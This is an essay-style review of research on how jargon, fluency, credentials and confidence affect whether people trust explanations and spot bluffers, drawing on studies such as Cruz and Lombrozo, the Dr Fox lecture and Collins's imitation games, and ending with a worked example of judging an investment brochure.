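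Cruz and Lombrozo defend their readers in a similar way. A technical term can stand for an explanation that somebody else has, and readers can use it to work out what to look up or whom to ask. In several of their experiments, jargon made people more willing to consult an expert before deciding. This is reasonable if the term is real and relevant, as most technical terms are. The researchers think their results depend on readers assuming that the terms are real and relevant, and that a more sceptical audience might react differently.

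### A follow-up question, or an attempt to explain

If people are satisfied because they see no gap, pointing out the gap should make them less satisfied. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of pointing it out.

In an experiment with 1,026 people, participants rated how satisfying an explanation was, tried to answer a follow-up question about it, and then rated it again. Only complete explanations contained the answer. Participants rated circular explanations with jargon about 0.95 points more satisfying than those without it before the question, and about 0.55 points more satisfying afterwards.

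In the other experiment, 512 people read two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, and then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon. Writing their own explanations reduced the rating advantage of jargon from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. Most of the change came from lower ratings for the explanations with jargon, but ratings for the plain ones also rose a little, perhaps because people found they couldn't do much better themselves.

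These experiments are better evidence for the gap theory than the earlier statistics, because the researchers changed how people saw the explanation. Both remedies take little effort and require no knowledge of the subject. But about half of the effect remained, so a reader who has tried to explain something and failed may still give the jargon too much credit.

The 512 people also predicted how someone else would rate their own explanations. After reading jargon, they expected ratings about 0.8 points higher than after reading a plain version, but the gap fell to about 0.2 once they had written their explanations. People underrated their explanations whether or not they had read jargon, although Cruz and Lombrozo had predicted that readers of jargon would overrate theirs.

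Another 421 people then rated a selection of these explanations. Only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon still contained any. Those that did scored 0.92 points higher than explanations by people who had read a plain version, while those without jargon did not score reliably higher. So people can pick up jargon they don't understand and impress others with it without intending to bluff.

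### Neuroscience, equations and long words

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, and added irrelevant information about brain regions to some of the explanations. Laypeople and students taking a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with this information, especially when the explanations were bad, but neuroscience experts did not. Later experiments confirmed the effect of the wording, but attempts to replicate a related claim, that a picture of a brain is persuasive in itself, mostly found little or no effect.

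In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), the Swedish mathematician Kimmo Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, one of them with an added sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper. On average, they rated the abstract with the meaningless equation higher in quality. As with the neuroscience, the effect appeared mainly among people who couldn't check the added material, and those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine didn't show it.

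*People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey* (Preston, 2014) describes a study in which claims were more persuasive when they looked scientific. According to a later note on the article, other researchers tried and failed to repeat the study, and one of its authors, the food researcher Brian Wansink, has had many papers retracted or corrected over problems with data.

Other experiments found that difficult wording makes a bad impression. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer took graduate school application essays and replaced ordinary words with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Readers thought less of the altered essays than of the originals. In another experiment, readers of a clumsy translation of Descartes judged the author less intelligent than readers of a simpler translation did, even when they knew the author was Descartes.

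In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) had 650 people read descriptions of new technologies. Jargon made the descriptions harder to process, and readers then resisted the message more. *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, which appears to analyse the same experiment, reports that jargon disrupted reading even when readers had definitions of the terms. Readers of jargon also identified less with the science community and reported less interest in science.

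Cruz and Lombrozo's results reconcile most of these findings. Researchers who found that people liked jargon had usually added it to poor explanations and asked how satisfying the explanations were. Those who found that people disliked it had usually replaced plain words with jargon in fairly complete texts and asked how easy the texts were to understand.

Oppenheimer's results with essays are consistent with this too, though he studied long words in general rather than jargon. An application essay isn't missing a mechanism that a long word could supply. Readers also know roughly what "utilise" means, so they can see that "use" would have done just as well, but they can't tell whether "base excision repair" is a necessary term.

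### False claims in scientific language

Most of those explanations were about real phenomena. Other researchers have tested whether scientific language makes people believe false claims, which is closer to the problem of fraud.

ScienceAlert described four online experiments, each with between 382 and 605 volunteers, that used two made-up stories, one about genetically modified organisms causing cancer and one about a virus being a bioweapon. Volunteers who trusted science were more likely to be influenced by versions in scientific language than by those in lay terms, so someone imitating an expert can exploit that trust. According to Lab Manager, reminding people of the value of critical evaluation made them believe the false claims less, but reminding them of the value of trusting science didn't.

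Making false claims look scientific may have a modest effect on their credibility. In *Alternative science against the corrupt elites?*, an experiment published in August 2026, 900 adults in Singapore read false claims about COVID-19 vaccines and genetically modified food. The scientific-looking versions had a formal tone, structured reasoning, made-up statistics and a false conclusion about cause and effect. Participants found these versions more credible than the plain ones (Cohen's d = 0.38). They found the plain versions less credible than a text on an unrelated topic, and the scientific-looking versions about as credible as that text.

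The scientific style made people less willing to eat genetically modified food but had no detectable effect on their plans to get vaccinated. Adding an accusation of censorship, as many conspiracy theorists do, made the claims less credible. People who were confident with numbers seemed more easily influenced about the risks of vaccines, but only when the claims did not allege censorship, and the researchers treat this finding as provisional.

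The researchers changed the tone, statistics and reasoning at once, so the experiment can't show how much the vocabulary contributed. Made-up figures are also evidence of a sort, so a reader who is deceived by them isn't being irrational in finding them more persuasive than a bare assertion.

People also react very differently to the same kind of language. *Navigating persuasive strategies in online health misinformation* reports interviews with older adults about posts they might see online. One participant believed a claim that sunscreen causes breast cancer because the speaker "named the chemicals". Another, faced with terms that "a regular person won't understand", said they would look up the words. The second participant treated the jargon as a reason to check, without deciding in advance whether it was honest.

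### Sentences with no meaning

In 2015, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate how profound sentences with no intended meaning were, which avoided the question of whether the sentences were true. A computer generated them by combining buzzwords into grammatical sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". A person's average rating over ten such sentences became known as their bullshit receptivity.

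Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016), in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio*, gave the ten sentences to 196 Americans, who rated them 2.66 out of 5 on average, a little below "fairly profound". They report Craig Dalton's objection that some of the sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", might mean something to a Buddhist. Pennycook and colleagues replied that bullshit depends on the sender, not the receiver, so a sentence made of random buzzwords is still bullshit if someone finds it profound. This is close to Frankfurt's definition. Cohen's definition concerns only the text, so under it Dalton would have a point if Buddhists could agree on a plain version of the sentence.

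A high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone is bad at recognising nonsense, because some people rate everything highly. Suppose three people rate nonsense sentences and real proverbs from 1 to 6:

| | Nonsense | Proverbs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clara | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Ben and Clara have the same low receptivity, but only Clara can tell nonsense from sense, because Ben dislikes both. Psychologists call the difference in the last column bullshit sensitivity. Like Ben, someone who dismisses all difficult language will never fall for an obscure fraud, but also can't learn from an obscure expert.

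Erlandsson, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, asked 1,015 Swedes to rate the meaningfulness of seven nonsense sentences and seven genuine ones, such as "Your teacher can open the door, but you have to step in". The nonsense sentences averaged about 2.6 out of 6 and the genuine ones about 4.3, so people on the whole could tell the difference. People who rated one kind highly also tended to rate the other highly, but the correlation was only 0.21. Pfattheicher and Schindler had found a correlation of 0.52 between ratings of nonsense and of what they called mundane statements, although their example, "A wet person does not fear the rain", sounds more like a proverb.

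People who did well on a test of reflective thinking rated the nonsense lower (a correlation of −0.35) and the genuine sentences slightly higher (0.16). If they had simply rated everything lower, both correlations would have been negative. More reflective people therefore seem better at telling the two apart.

These results don't show how people handle jargon. The nonsense sentences use mostly familiar words, such as "hidden", "meaning" and "beauty", so readers can see for themselves that the sentences mean nothing, which they can't do when a sentence relies on technical terms they don't know.

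### Corporate buzzwords

In 2008 a design firm explained its new Pepsi logo in a document that later leaked. The document included the sentence "The Pepsi DNA finds its origin in the dynamic of perimeter oscillations." According to Munis (2026), in *Liking corporate BS may be a sign you're bad at decision-making*, the redesign cost $1 million, and the firm's founder eventually admitted that the explanation was bullshit.

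In *The Corporate Bullshit Receptivity Scale*, Cornell psychologist Shane Littrell (2026) presents a scale that measures how much people are impressed by corporate bullshit, which he calls "semantically empty and often confusing". In four studies, 1,018 working adults in the United States and Canada rated how much "business savvy" was expressed by real quotations from business leaders and by meaningless sentences that an algorithm had assembled from buzzwords.

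People who were more impressed by the empty sentences did worse on tests of analytic thinking and fluid intelligence, as Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *New study finds link between receptivity to "corporate bullshit" and weaker leadership*. They were more likely to find mission statements inspiring, to see their bosses as charismatic, and to use exaggerated or misleading language themselves to impress others. They also did worse on a test of choosing how to handle situations at work. Receptivity to the empty sentences predicted this result better than any other measure, and it was distinct from a general liking for business language.

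Littrell's study can't show whether buzzwords make people worse at their jobs, because he didn't randomly expose some employees to more of them. Weak reasoning may lead people both to admire empty sentences and to choose badly in the test. He could adjust for the reasoning ability he measured, but no short test measures it perfectly. The test also used written scenarios, so a title like *People Prone to Corporate Bullshit Tend to Make Worse Leaders* overstates the evidence. Littrell says the scale isn't ready for use in hiring, and he wants to compare scores with sales figures and supervisors' ratings.

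Littrell also told Kara-Yakoubian that buzzwords and jargon are "often red flags that you're being misled". He may be right about some offices, but he studied listeners, not the managers who use these words. To test his claim, he would have to compare how often misleading and honest managers use them. In an office where everyone has to say "leverage" to get promoted, both groups would use the word about equally often, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

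### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

Listeners usually know something about the speaker. Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, tested how much this matters when the words mean nothing. They showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two pieces of gobbledegook, one attributed to a scientist in front of a chalkboard and the other to a spiritual guru in front of stars. They randomly assigned the statements to the speakers.

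People rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale, and rated it higher in every country. The difference was smallest in Japan, China and India, and smaller among religious people than among others. Participants also spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement (a median of 28.3 seconds, compared with 27.0), perhaps because they thought it more worth the effort.

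In total, 76% of participants rated the scientist's gobbledegook at or above the middle of the scale, and 55% did so for the guru's. Hoogeveen and colleagues doubt that this shows mass gullibility. The most common answer was the exact middle, which many people may have used to mean "I can't tell", and participants gained nothing by being right. It also makes sense, if you can't judge a statement, to rely on your opinion of the people who make such statements. Scientists have been right about many things that sounded absurd at first, such as injecting people with part of a virus to prevent disease.

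The experiment confirms one half of Sperber's guru effect, that people are more generous to nonsense from someone they respect. It didn't test the other half, that the obscurity itself then adds to their respect, because it had no clear statement from the same scientist for comparison. Cruz and Lombrozo changed the wording but didn't give the author a reputation. An experiment that varied both the wording and the speaker's reputation could show whether jargon helps a respected speaker more than an unknown one, as Sperber's account implies.

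### The risk in easy text

Jargon can make an empty explanation seem complete, but plain language also carries a risk, because it may make readers too sure of themselves. Psychologists call this the easiness effect, and *A new dimension of simplified science communication* summarises a decade of research on it. Non-experts who read an easier version of a scientific text found it more credible. They were also more confident that they could judge the matter on their own, and in several studies they had less desire to ask an expert.

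An easy text often leaves out what made the question hard. A patient who reads that a drug "lowers the risk of a heart attack" understands every word but may not think to ask by how much, or for whom. If she had read the technical version, she would probably have realized that she didn't know enough to decide.

The evidence is mixed, though. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, gave 1,192 people a text with varying amounts of jargon. Unlike in earlier studies, readers of the plainer text didn't become overconfident or think the author less expert. They also judged the author to have more integrity and better intentions. The study didn't repeat any earlier experiment exactly, so the difference may lie in the text it used. Still, given the large sample, the easiness effect now looks less dependable.

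Experts who write plainly seem to gain trust without losing authority. This is encouraging for honest experts, but dishonest ones can write plainly too and presumably get the same benefit.

The experiment on investors by Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp gives a more detailed picture of how easy text affects checking. They asked 203 people to value a fictional sporting-goods company after reading a press release with mixed results. Half got a readable version, with short sentences and helpful headings, and half got a less readable version with the same data. Participants could also look at three outside opinions, which were either all favourable or all unfavourable. The American Accounting Association published these average valuations, on a scale from 1 to 11:

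| | Favourable outside opinions | Unfavourable outside opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Readable release | 6.90 | 6.80 |
| Less readable release | 6.91 | 6.10 |

The outside opinions made a difference of 0.81 points for people who read the less readable release, but only 0.10 points for people who read the more readable one. People who read the less readable release also felt less comfortable judging the company. Among the 75 people who looked at no outside opinions, those who read the more readable release valued the company more highly, even though both releases contained the same figures.

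Asay and colleagues suggest that readable reports may lead investors to rely too much on the company's own account. But we can't tell from the experiment whether the company or its critics were closer to the truth, because both were fictional. If the critics had been wrong, the people who ignored them would have done better.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen takes the worry about easy text further in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). He argues that because nobody has time to investigate everything, people need some signal that they have thought about a question for long enough. Often the signal is a feeling of clarity: ideas seem to fit together, explanations come easily, and no questions seem to remain. Someone who wants to stop people from thinking can produce this feeling deliberately.

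Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic scores. A conspiracy theory gives believers a quick explanation for almost any event, including evidence against the theory. A single number for the quality of a school or student makes comparisons easy and draws attention away from whatever the number leaves out. Neither has to be hard to understand. On this view, a deceiver can use jargon to make people think someone else has the missing part of the explanation, or use clarity to make them think nothing is missing.

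Nguyen presents an argument, not measurements, and the mixed results on the easiness effect are a reason not to assume that clear text usually has this power. But he identifies a weakness in the remedies that Cruz and Lombrozo tested. Trying to explain something yourself reveals gaps in an explanation, but not whether a complete, easily repeated explanation is false. For example, an investor could have explained Madoff's strategy to a friend quite well without discovering that it was false.

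## Whether people can tell a bluffer from an expert

A bluffer ought to be easier to catch at a lecture or in conversation than in writing, because the audience can ask questions. Researchers have tested this by having people pretend to know a subject, or to belong to a group, while others judge them.

### The Doctor Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published an experiment in which an actor gave a meaningless lecture to professionals. According to *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977), they wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecturer could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something, even if the content was irrelevant, contradictory and meaningless.

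Researchers introduced an actor as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. He lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing. The researchers had coached him to fill the lecture with double talk, invented words and contradictions, and to deliver it with warmth and jokes.

His 55 listeners included psychiatrists, psychologists and educators. One group heard him in person and two watched a recording. They rated him very favourably, and at least one person claimed to have read his publications. According to the statistics magazine Significance, the live audience asked many questions, liked his replies and suspected nothing. Presumably none of them knew enough game theory to check his answers.

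The study had serious flaws. No comparison group heard a real expert, who might have got even better ratings. Listeners answered yes-or-no questions, and people tend to agree with whatever is on a questionnaire. The questions were also about the lecturer, such as whether he had used enough examples, and none were about whether the listeners had learned anything.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, tested these objections one at a time by showing the original footage to several groups of students. According to Kurtz (2014), in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, they dropped the flattering introduction, replaced yes or no answers with six-point scales, turned positive questions into negative ones, and warned some students about the tendency to agree. They also showed the lecture to graduate students who had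 studied game theory. Every group still rated Fox favourably, but when asked whether they had learned anything from him, almost all the students said no.

So the students had enjoyed the performance without believing it had taught them anything. This is more reassuring than the original result, but it doesn't show that they had recognised a bluffer. Someone who learns nothing from a lecture may decide the lecturer is a real expert who can't teach, or that the subject is too hard. The question itself may also have prompted their doubts. FORRT's *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists this as the only attempt to repeat the study and records the outcome as mixed.

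In a follow-up that Discover described, 207 students watched lectures that varied in how much they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-question test. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures with more content. When it was seductive, their ratings didn't depend on content, although their test scores did. Students also scored higher on the test after the seductive lectures, so there is some reason to prefer a lively speaker.

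The original study became famous, but many people who cited it had never watched the recording. Kurtz reports that another researcher wrote to 70 authors who had cited the study, and only 5 of the 48 who replied had seen the footage. Babad admitted that he had once cited it without watching the tape.

### Questions from an insider

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, had people who could check the answers ask the questions. In their Imitation Game, a judge sends written questions to two people he can't see and has to say which one belongs to his own group and which is pretending. The real member answers naturally. Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence on an older version of this game.

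Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a person can come to understand a practice by talking for long enough with the people who do it, without ever doing it themselves. They call this interactional expertise, and they call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. A sports coach who never played the sport may have only the interactional kind.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) found that judges could not distinguish people who had long shared a group's language from its real members, but could distinguish those who had not. The experiments began with colour-blindness. In one version, colour-blind people pretended to have normal colour vision, and judges with normal vision questioned them. In the other, people with normal vision pretended to be colour-blind, and the judges were colour-blind. The colour-blind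 people passed, while the people with normal vision did worse. Collins, quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), explains that colour-blind people have been immersed in other people's talk about colour all their lives. Most people with normal vision have no such practice in talking about colour-blindness.

The outcome also depends on what the judge asks. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, discuss an example from two of their critics, Ribeiro and Lima. People with normal vision tend to believe that colour-blind people read traffic lights by position. Colour-blind people know that this is wrong and that others believe it, so a colour-blind judge can ask how someone reads a traffic light and listen for that mistake. This is a much better question than one that an outsider would find difficult, because the pretender doesn't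 realise that he needs to be careful.

Judges who belong to the group being imitated can still ask useless questions. In *Expert opinions*, Reisz (2007) tried to tell a man from a woman pretending to be a man. He began by asking for their favourite chat-up line. After six questions he was virtually certain which was the man, but he was wrong.

*Who are you?* (2026) reports a more recent game in which questioners had to tell a particular person from an impersonator by asking questions. They succeeded in 17 of 30 games (57%), which is not reliably better than guessing. With so few games, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. Average confidence was 86% among those who chose correctly and 72% among those who chose wrongly.

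### A sociologist among physicists

Collins had his own interactional expertise tested. He had spent about a decade among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as the collision of two dense stars. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he could argue with them.

In 2000, for example, Collins told Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO, that LIGO needed more research on noise before it could build its four-kilometre detectors with confidence. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype was already quiet enough, because the new detectors would be a hundred times as long and the same unwanted movement would therefore matter a hundred times less. Collins then asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", which the large detectors would need to strengthen the light inside them. It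 hadn't, and Barish conceded that the new arrangement might bring new noise, although he considered that kind of noise boring and solvable. Finding this weak point required Collins to know how the large detectors would differ from the prototype.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a test in which a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, and both Collins, a sociologist, and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine other physicists in the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one was by Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two chose Collins as the real physicist.

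Nobody identified him correctly, but the result is less decisive than it sounds. Only two people chose, and if they had tossed coins, both would have been wrong one time in four. Collins and Evans also say that the test excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and that the organisers edited out obvious stylistic clues.

The ban on mathematics is the most controversial of these rules. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* pointed out that one mathematical problem would surely have exposed him. Collins and Evans argued that physicists don't use mathematics in meetings or when judging grant proposals, and that many hardly need it at all. The Physics World reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said that mathematics was central to his work.

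Both sides have a point, because they are interested in different abilities. Collins objects to calling the test a hoax, and it was a reasonable way to find out whether he understood the field's arguments. He seems to have understood them well. But a university hiring someone to analyse data would need to ask for a calculation, because his other answers would badly mislead it.

About a decade later, Collins took a new test with eight questions, such as whether a detector could separate two identical signals that arrived a second apart. Eight other people answered the same questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without knowing who wrote it, for a maximum total of 32. Each column shows the average marks from a different kind of marker.

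| Who answered | Four gravitational-wave physicists | Two physicists from other fields | Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Two other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 22 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 23 | 17 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 18 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 18 | 27 | 20 |

The specialists rated the real experts and Collins far above everyone else. They marked the astronomers nearly as low as the social scientists, even though the astronomers worked alongside gravitational-wave physicists. The two social scientists with no special knowledge gave everyone about the same mark, with Collins's the highest. One of the physicists from other fields was hardly better at telling the groups apart, giving all four marks between 17 and 19.

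Collins concludes that the public are "very easy to fool". Two markers are too few to support such a broad claim, but the pattern makes sense. Everyone had the same texts, and only those who knew the physics could reliably tell the good answers from the bad.

The test also showed that Collins's knowledge was out of date. One question asked what kinds of noise a detector would avoid by being underground. Collins answered that wind changes the density of the air, which slightly changes its pull on the mirrors. This had been a respectable answer ten years earlier, but physicists had since become more concerned about tiny ripples in the ground. When Collins marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were all wrong, and he made many inquiries before he found out that the mistake was his. He had sincerely believed his answer, and he was still fluent enough to score 25 out of 32.

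### When the judge can't ask

*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) tested how well insiders can spot pretenders without asking questions. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a busy road, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges, some blind and some sighted, decided whether each description was genuine. Like Cohen's d, the score in this table measures the distance between two groups in standard deviations, and 0 means the judges did no better than guessing.

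| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Judges did best when the pretenders were imitating the judges' own group. With a halfway cut-off, a score of 0.94 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for a score of 0.44. The specialists fell in between, although their lead over other sighted people could be due to chance.

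Sighted judges caught blind pretenders more often than they would have by guessing, so the pretenders didn't pass as easily as Collins's theory predicts. But blind judges seem to have caught sighted pretenders even more easily, which at least agrees with the direction of the earlier results.

The texts suggest that the insiders were noticing which details a writer mentioned. One blind person described using a straight stretch of curb to line up with the crossing, and waving a hand forward to warn drivers who might be turning right. A sighted pretender mentioned the sound of traffic, the button and the beeping signal, which are what a sighted person would think of. Blind people's descriptions were also much longer, averaging 338 words against 184 for the imitations, so some judges may have done better by assuming that longer descriptions were real. That assumption would have helped little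 with the descriptions of crossing as a sighted person, where the averages were 85 and 77 words.

Even blind judges were limited because they had only a finished description and couldn't ask the follow-up question that would have settled a doubtful case. The judges as a whole were right about 59% of the time.

### Fluent bluffing and invented terms

A bluffer who has never spent time among experts has to improvise. *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (Martin Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of how well people do this, with 1,017 participants in total. The researchers asked people to write convincing explanations of concepts, some of them invented, such as "subjunctive scaling". Others then rated how accurate and satisfying the explanations seemed.

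People who produced more convincing bullshit did better on tests of cognitive ability, and readers also judged them to be more intelligent. Vocabulary may explain part of this link, since it helps with both the tests and the explanations. A listener who is impressed by a fluent bluffer may therefore be right that the bluffer is intelligent but wrong to infer that they know anything about the topic, which may be made up, as "subjunctive scaling" is.

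Readers in that study had to judge the explanations as they stood. Invented terms are more useful in questions, because the questioner knows that the right answer is "I've never heard of it". Delroy Paulhus and colleagues turned this into a test in 2003. Their overclaiming questionnaire asks people how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, a fifth of them invented. The physics terms, for example, include the invented "plates of parallax". Someone who recognises the real terms and rejects the invented ones probably knows the subject, while someone who claims to know them all is overclaiming.

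People often claim knowledge they don't have, even when they have little to gain. John Jerrim, Phil Parker and Nikki Shure (2019) analysed a survey that included three invented mathematical terms, answered by about 40,000 fifteen-year-olds in nine English-speaking countries. Boys claimed to know these terms more often than girls did, and pupils from richer homes more often than those from poorer ones.

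But someone who fails such a test may not be knowingly bluffing. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning (2015) found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of invented terms such as "annualized credit", regardless of how much they actually knew. Warning people that some terms were invented didn't weaken the link between feeling expert and overclaiming. In another experiment, people who felt good at geography after an easy quiz were more likely to say they knew places that don't exist. People who overclaimed seem to have assumed that, as experts, they must know the term.

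Asking about invented terms is therefore a better test of whether to rely on someone's claims than of whether he is honest. A real expert with a high opinion of himself might also claim to recognize "annualized credit", an invented term that resembles several real ones.

### How well people detect lies

People are poor at detecting lies when they have only a speaker's words and manner to go on. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled 206 studies with 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They identified 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. They were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to call a statement a lie when it was one as when it was true. Such a verdict would raise a 2% suspicion of fraud to 2.4%. Police officers and others who judge honesty for a living did no better than students.

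In a second analysis, from 2008, Bond and DePaulo found that judges hardly differed in their ability to detect lies. Speakers differed much more in how honest they seemed, whether or not they were telling the truth. A listener who feels sure that someone is honest may therefore be responding only to an honest manner. This is consistent with word-counting studies, which have found only weak verbal cues to lying.

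In most of these studies, judges could not ask questions and had no background information. When Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave judges some facts about the situation, such as what would normally happen, accuracy rose to about 75%.

Questioning can help even more. In experiments that Levine and colleagues published in 2014, people played a quiz with a partner who tempted them to look at the answers while the experimenter was out of the room. Five experienced interrogators then conducted 89 interviews and correctly judged whether the person had cheated in 97.8% of them. Students who only watched recordings of some of these interviews were right 93.6% of the time, so identifying the cheaters didn't take special skill at spotting liars once the interrogators had asked the right questions.

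People are unlikely to reach an accuracy of nearly 98% when judging fraudulent experts. The interrogators knew exactly what the cheating would have been, and many cheaters confessed. A bluffer who believes his own theory has nothing to confess, and his questioner may not be able to recognize a good answer. Still, it is striking that the students did so well once somebody else had asked the right questions, when similar students do barely better than chance with ordinary recordings.

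### Credentials when the testimony is hard

Jurors have to judge expert witnesses without being able to check what they say, and usually without questioning them directly. Joel Cooper, Elizabeth Bennett and Holly Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a recorded trial in which a man claimed that industrial chemicals had made him ill. A scientist with either outstanding or more modest credentials testified for him, in either fairly plain or very complex language. Better credentials made the scientist more persuasive when his testimony was complex, but made no real difference when it was plain.

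These jurors took difficult language as a reason to rely on the expert's credentials instead of the argument, not as a sign of fraud. That is sensible up to a point, because bluffers are probably rarer at a good university than in the general public, but it also exposes jurors to Sperber's guru effect.

Jurors may also consider what the witness has to gain. In later experiments, Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus (2000) found that mock jurors tended to disbelieve experts who testified often and for high fees. This effect also depended on the testimony being hard to follow.

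Even specialists use reputation to decide what deserves their attention. Joe Weber pioneered the search for gravitational waves, and his claims to have found them were controversial. In 1996 he published a paper reporting that his old signals matched bursts of gamma rays from space. When Collins asked physicists about it, he discovered that he was the only person who had read it. Weber's credibility had fallen so low that they ignored the paper. In 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of the main online archive for physics preprints, and Collins says that to an outsider it looks like a possible Nobel-winning discovery. The physicists knew something about Weber that a reader couldn't learn from the text, but relying on reputation would also make them overlook a discredited colleague who was right for once.

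### Confidence before and after a mistake

Confident speakers have an advantage until listeners learn how accurate they are. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors assess two witnesses. One was certain of everything, and the other was certain about the main point but unsure about a minor detail. The jurors initially found the fully certain witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about the minor detail, they trusted the other one more, because she had known which part of her memory was weak.

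Listeners care about calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, at least when someone shows them the errors. Outside an experiment, they usually have to find the errors themselves. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found that when people learned how accurate their advisers had been, they gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When this information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were more influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser seemed, the less interested people were in buying the record that could have shown whether the confidence was justified.

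How a speaker expresses confidence matters too. In experiments that Tenney and colleagues published in 2019, overconfident people made a better first impression than cautious ones. After participants saw how both had performed, they thought less of the overconfident people who had stated their confidence in words. But they still preferred those who had shown it only through their manner, such as posture and tone of voice. The researchers suggest that these people kept plausible deniability because they had never made a specific claim that turned out to be false.

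## How to judge a claim you cannot follow

A listener who can't rely on wording or manner can still learn a good deal by asking the right questions in order. Of the six steps below, some are based on experiments and others only on argument, and nobody seems to have tested all six together.

This section uses one invented example throughout. A family friend invites Maria to invest in a fund. The brochure says, "Our market-neutral platform harvests the volatility risk premium through delta-hedged option overlays, delivering 1% a month with minimal drawdown." Maria has $10,000 to invest and doesn't know any of these terms.

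### 1. Ask what kind of claim it is and what depends on it

Different claims need different evidence, and many don't need to be judged. Larson points out that readers could spend the time it takes to decipher obscure writing on something more likely to be worthwhile. Someone who comes across a baffling post about quantum gravity can ignore it if they have no decision to make that depends on it.

The usual mistake with a claim you cannot follow is to form an opinion on it anyway. When experts judge questions outside their field on their own reading of the evidence, philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing". Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices who try to settle disputes between experts do much the same thing and are at least as unreliable.

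Maria only has to decide whether to hand over $10,000, and she can do that without mastering option pricing or finding out whether the managers are crooks. The brochure combines a theory about options with a claim about past returns, and she can check the returns without understanding the theory.

### 2. Restate it in your own words

Trying to restate a claim helps you tell whether you lack background or the claim lacks content. Maria looks up the terms. "Market-neutral" means the results shouldn't depend on whether shares rise or fall. Options can work like insurance against price swings, and the "volatility risk premium" is the amount by which buyers of this insurance overpay on average. "Delta-hedged" means the manager keeps adjusting other holdings so that small price moves roughly cancel out. A "drawdown" is a fall from an earlier high.

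She can now write: "The fund sells insurance against big swings in share prices, and profits because buyers pay a bit too much for it." That is a real business, so most of the jargon meant something and she had only lacked the background. But she gets stuck on "minimal drawdown". Insurers sometimes have to pay large claims, and she can't see how the fund avoids this. She understands every word, so a dictionary won't help. Either the brochure leaves something out or the answer is obvious to specialists, and she will have to ask.

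Readers who know a specialist can use Larson's version of this step, which is to ask experts to translate the text into non-specialist language, then identify its claims and the arguments for them. If the experts can't do this, the text is obscure and not merely technical.

Looking up even one term can expose a bluff. Larson notes that Alan Sokal's parody cited a book on "Radon measure" and suggested a connection with the radioactive element radon. The measure is named after the mathematician Johann Radon, which an editor could have learned in a minute.

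The restatement shouldn't contain any of the original terms, because it is easy to rearrange them and feel that one has understood them. Writing it down matters too. In one of Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, people whose explanations left out the jargon they had read could not reliably predict how others would rate those explanations until they had written them.

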